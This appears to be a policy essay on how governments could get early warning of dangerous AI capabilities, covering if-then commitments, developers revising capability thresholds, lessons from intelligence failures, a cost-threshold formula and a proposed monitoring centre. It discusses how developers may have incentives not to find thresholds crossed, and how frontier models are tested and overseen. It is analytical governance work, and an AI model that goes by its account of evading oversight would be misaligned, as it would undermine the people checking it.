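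In a passage from Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, reproduced by Rad Geek People's Daily, Scott Alexander says that any single advance tends to look like a mere trick, while dismissing many of them looks like "culpable moving of goalposts". An official who judges each model as it arrives sees only single advances. A trigger written two years earlier would force the official to compare the model with what people considered dangerous then.

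The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) argues that developers should commit to having specific protections in place if a model has a specific ability. People can agree to this before they agree on whether the ability is coming, and nobody has to slow down until it arrives. Some companies have acted on such commitments. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warning alerts, or that they could not rule out that the models had crossed a capability threshold.

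*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares two models from April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached the company's High level for cybersecurity, so OpenAI added safeguards and a programme for trusted users. Claude Mythos Preview was better at hacking but triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy, which had no cyber threshold. Anthropic still chose to restrict Mythos more tightly than OpenAI restricted GPT-5.5 under its rules, which weakens the comparison as an argument for triggers. But that choice depended on the judgment of Anthropic's managers, and another company might have released the model.

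Triggers can fail even at companies that try to use them. After two and a half years with its policy, Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that preset capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. It also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available before the results of such studies come in.

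If crossing a trigger brings burdensome requirements, the developer also has a reason not to find that a model has crossed it. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic gave this as a reason for changing its policy. The new policy dropped one threshold for automated research, a model that could fully replace an entry-level researcher at the company. It kept only a higher one, a model that can compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. There may be good reasons for each revision, but a trigger is not fixed if the developer can rewrite it this often.

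AI researchers are also divided over red lines, thresholds that would set off a large response. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a former employee of a leading developer called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Even supporters said that phrases like "autonomous self-improvement" are hard to measure and that compliance would be hard to check.

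That remark suggests that a simple rule is good enough to trigger small steps, such as an outside test within two weeks and a written decision by a named official within four. It is much too crude a basis for deciding whether to disconnect a military network. Keeping the consequences small also gives the developer less to gain from hiding that a system has crossed the threshold. The rule works only if someone other than the developer takes the measurement and any change to it is public.

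### Why clear signals get lost

A warning can fail even when all the information is available. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter studied the best-known case in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). The United States had intelligence that Pearl Harbor was a possible target, but other reports pointed to Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines. Wohlstetter called this conflicting material "noise", according to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*. The correct reports were easy to pick out only after the attack, and earlier false alarms had made people less alert.

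Stanford University Press' *Pearl Harbor* adds that several government agencies each held some of the relevant information, and that security rules kept part of it from the people who needed it. Similarly, the British AI Security Institute found internally in February 2026 that hacking ability was growing faster than expected. That finding now looks like the best early sign of Mythos, but at the time it was one figure among many claims about AI.

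More information would not have solved the whole problem. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in the foreword to Wohlstetter's book that people don't rise to an occasion until they are sure it is the occasion, "which is usually too late" (quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018). He also warned against obsession with a few familiar dangers. Analysts who watch only for hacking, because it has already made headlines, could miss a model that finds submarines.

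The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that major intelligence failures came mostly from leaders who dismissed warnings, and only secondarily from analysts who missed the evidence. A false alarm can lead leaders to dismiss later warnings, as it did in Israel in 1973. Israeli commanders thought an attack more likely in May than they did in October, but none came in May. The chief of staff, David Elazar, lost so much credibility that he could not persuade his colleagues in October, when he was right and Egypt and Syria attacked.

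Elazar may even have been right to worry in May, since a warning can prevent the event it predicts. If an attacker calls off an operation because the defender has mobilised, the analyst who gave the warning looks foolish. The same could happen to an official who persuades a ministry to repair its networks before a dangerous model arrives, because if the repairs work, there will be no successful attack to justify the money.

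Counting correct predictions does not solve this problem. Betts repeats a story about a British official who served from 1903 to 1950 and denied every year that war was coming. The official missed both world wars but claimed to have been wrong only twice, which is a success rate of about 96 percent.

Officials may believe a warning and still not act on it. Davis (2003), in the CIA paper *Strategic Warning*, concludes from public records that American intelligence gave a general warning of a major terrorist attack before 11 September 2001, and that policymakers believed it but did not take protective measures to match. Davis thinks policymakers might have committed themselves more fully if they had reached the conclusion themselves, and so recommends involving them from the start, including in choosing what to watch. The paper also repeats an argument from other intelligence scholars that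 a government can limit damage better if it is prepared but has no specific warning than if it is warned but unprepared.

None of these remedies would make warning reliable. In a later book, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *In Print* (2007), Betts writes that even the best intelligence systems "will have big failures" and that improving one part of a system damages another. Making a warning system more sensitive, for example, will also produce more false alarms.

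### What each mistake would cost

If a state misses a warning, its networks may still be full of flaws when a rival's model can exploit them. Some of the damage could be permanent. Barnett considers the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can recall every copy. Barnett also thinks governments may not be able to tell when they are about to pass a point of no return, and therefore recommends acting early and conservatively.

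A false alarm can be dangerous in a different way. At the Capitol meeting summarised by the Federation of American Scientists, speakers warned that states may become more sensitive to perceived gaps in technology and miscalculate as a result. A rival that took Senator Warner's remark about classified systems literally might have rushed its own hacking programme or put its forces on alert. The United States would then have taken those preparations as confirmation of its fears.

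People disagree about whether officials are more likely to do too little or too much. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* argues that an official who acts on a false warning faces visible consequences, which discourages action. Sarma and colleagues note that the harm from preparing too little would be vivid, while the harm from preparing too much, such as research that never gets done, is spread out and easy to overlook. Both can be right, depending on the type of measure. Emergency measures are conspicuous, so officials will tend to take them too late. A quiet programme of precautions could grow for years without anyone asking whether it was worth the money.

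It is therefore a mistake to set one standard of evidence for everything. Suppose an action costs *C* whether or not the alarm is true, and prevents damage *B* if it is true. With a probability *p* that the threshold is near, the action is worth taking if

$$p > \frac{C}{B}$$

These invented figures show how much the answer can vary:

| Action | Cost | Damage prevented if the alarm is true | Act if the probability is above |
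|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for an outside test | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Repair the most exposed networks | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| Take important networks offline for months | 80 | 200 | 40% |
| Sabotage a rival's data centre | 950 | 1,000 | 95% |

The analyst with three independent signals, who puts the probability at 57 percent, should recommend taking networks offline. The analyst whose signals shared a cause, who puts it at 25 percent, should recommend only tests and repairs. Neither probability is nearly high enough to justify sabotage, because the rival may retaliate even if the alarm was right.

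The formula is easy to abuse. Anyone who estimates the damage to be high enough can justify any precaution, however unlikely the damage is. Sarma and colleagues also point out this danger. An estimate of the damage should therefore come with reasons, and people who don't stand to receive the money should check it.

In Blum and Paté-Cornell's model, the analyst updates the probabilities in every period, estimates how long the crisis will take to develop, and either raises an alert or waits for more evidence. Waiting does little harm while there is more time left than the response needs, but the analyst can only estimate how much time is left.

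### What a standing watch would collect

The Federation of American Scientists lists a government-wide centre for advanced AI risk among its policy options, partly modelled on the National Counterterrorism Center, which the United States set up after the 2001 attacks. It would bring together intelligence, policy analysis and operational planning. For military thresholds, such a centre might collect the following:

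| Evidence | How often | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Government tests of hacking and weapons-related skills, some with live defenders | every major model, and monthly for the strongest internal one | unreleased models, with safeguards off |
| Which models staff use internally, since when and with what restrictions | within days of a change | a legal duty to report |
| AI's part in research: experiments agents run, code they write, error rates, effect on the pace of progress | monthly | unredacted company data |
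| Large moves of chips from customers to training | weekly | reports from developers and cloud companies |
| Attempts to copy or steal a model | immediately | developers' security teams |
| Rival states' models, military tenders and recruitment | within days of a release, otherwise weekly | open weights, public records, secret intelligence |
| Job advertisements and gaps in regular publications | monthly | public records |
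| Data centre construction and chip sales | quarterly | satellite images, permits, company filings |

Construction takes years, so checking it every three months is enough. Three months is too long for tracking AI's part in research, because models can improve a lot between reports. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, and they cover unreleased models only if the company decides that those models pose significant extra risk.

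Most of the research figures exist only inside the companies. Sarma and colleagues propose that developers start recording these figures in a standard format now, even if they keep them private, so that they could share them securely later. A voluntary arrangement might begin that way, but a government that needs the figures during a dispute with a developer would want the legal right to see them.

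This access is risky, because a centre that stored copies of every developer's strongest model would be an obvious target for a rival's spies. It would be safer to run the tests on the developers' own machines, with government staff choosing the tasks and watching the results. The staff would need security clearances, and some would need recent experience of building or attacking such systems.

Before a signal appears, the centre should write down its likelihood ratio, its likely causes and the other signals that share those causes. Otherwise an analyst who already believes a threshold is near can give every new report a high ratio. A monthly record of every signal on the list, including those that did not appear, would gradually supply the baseline that nobody has today.

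The officials who would have to act on a warning should help choose the signals, as Davis recommends. They should also agree beforehand on the response to each alert level. Blum and Paté-Cornell's model assumes that such plans exist. Without them, a government would lose part of its warning time deciding how to respond.
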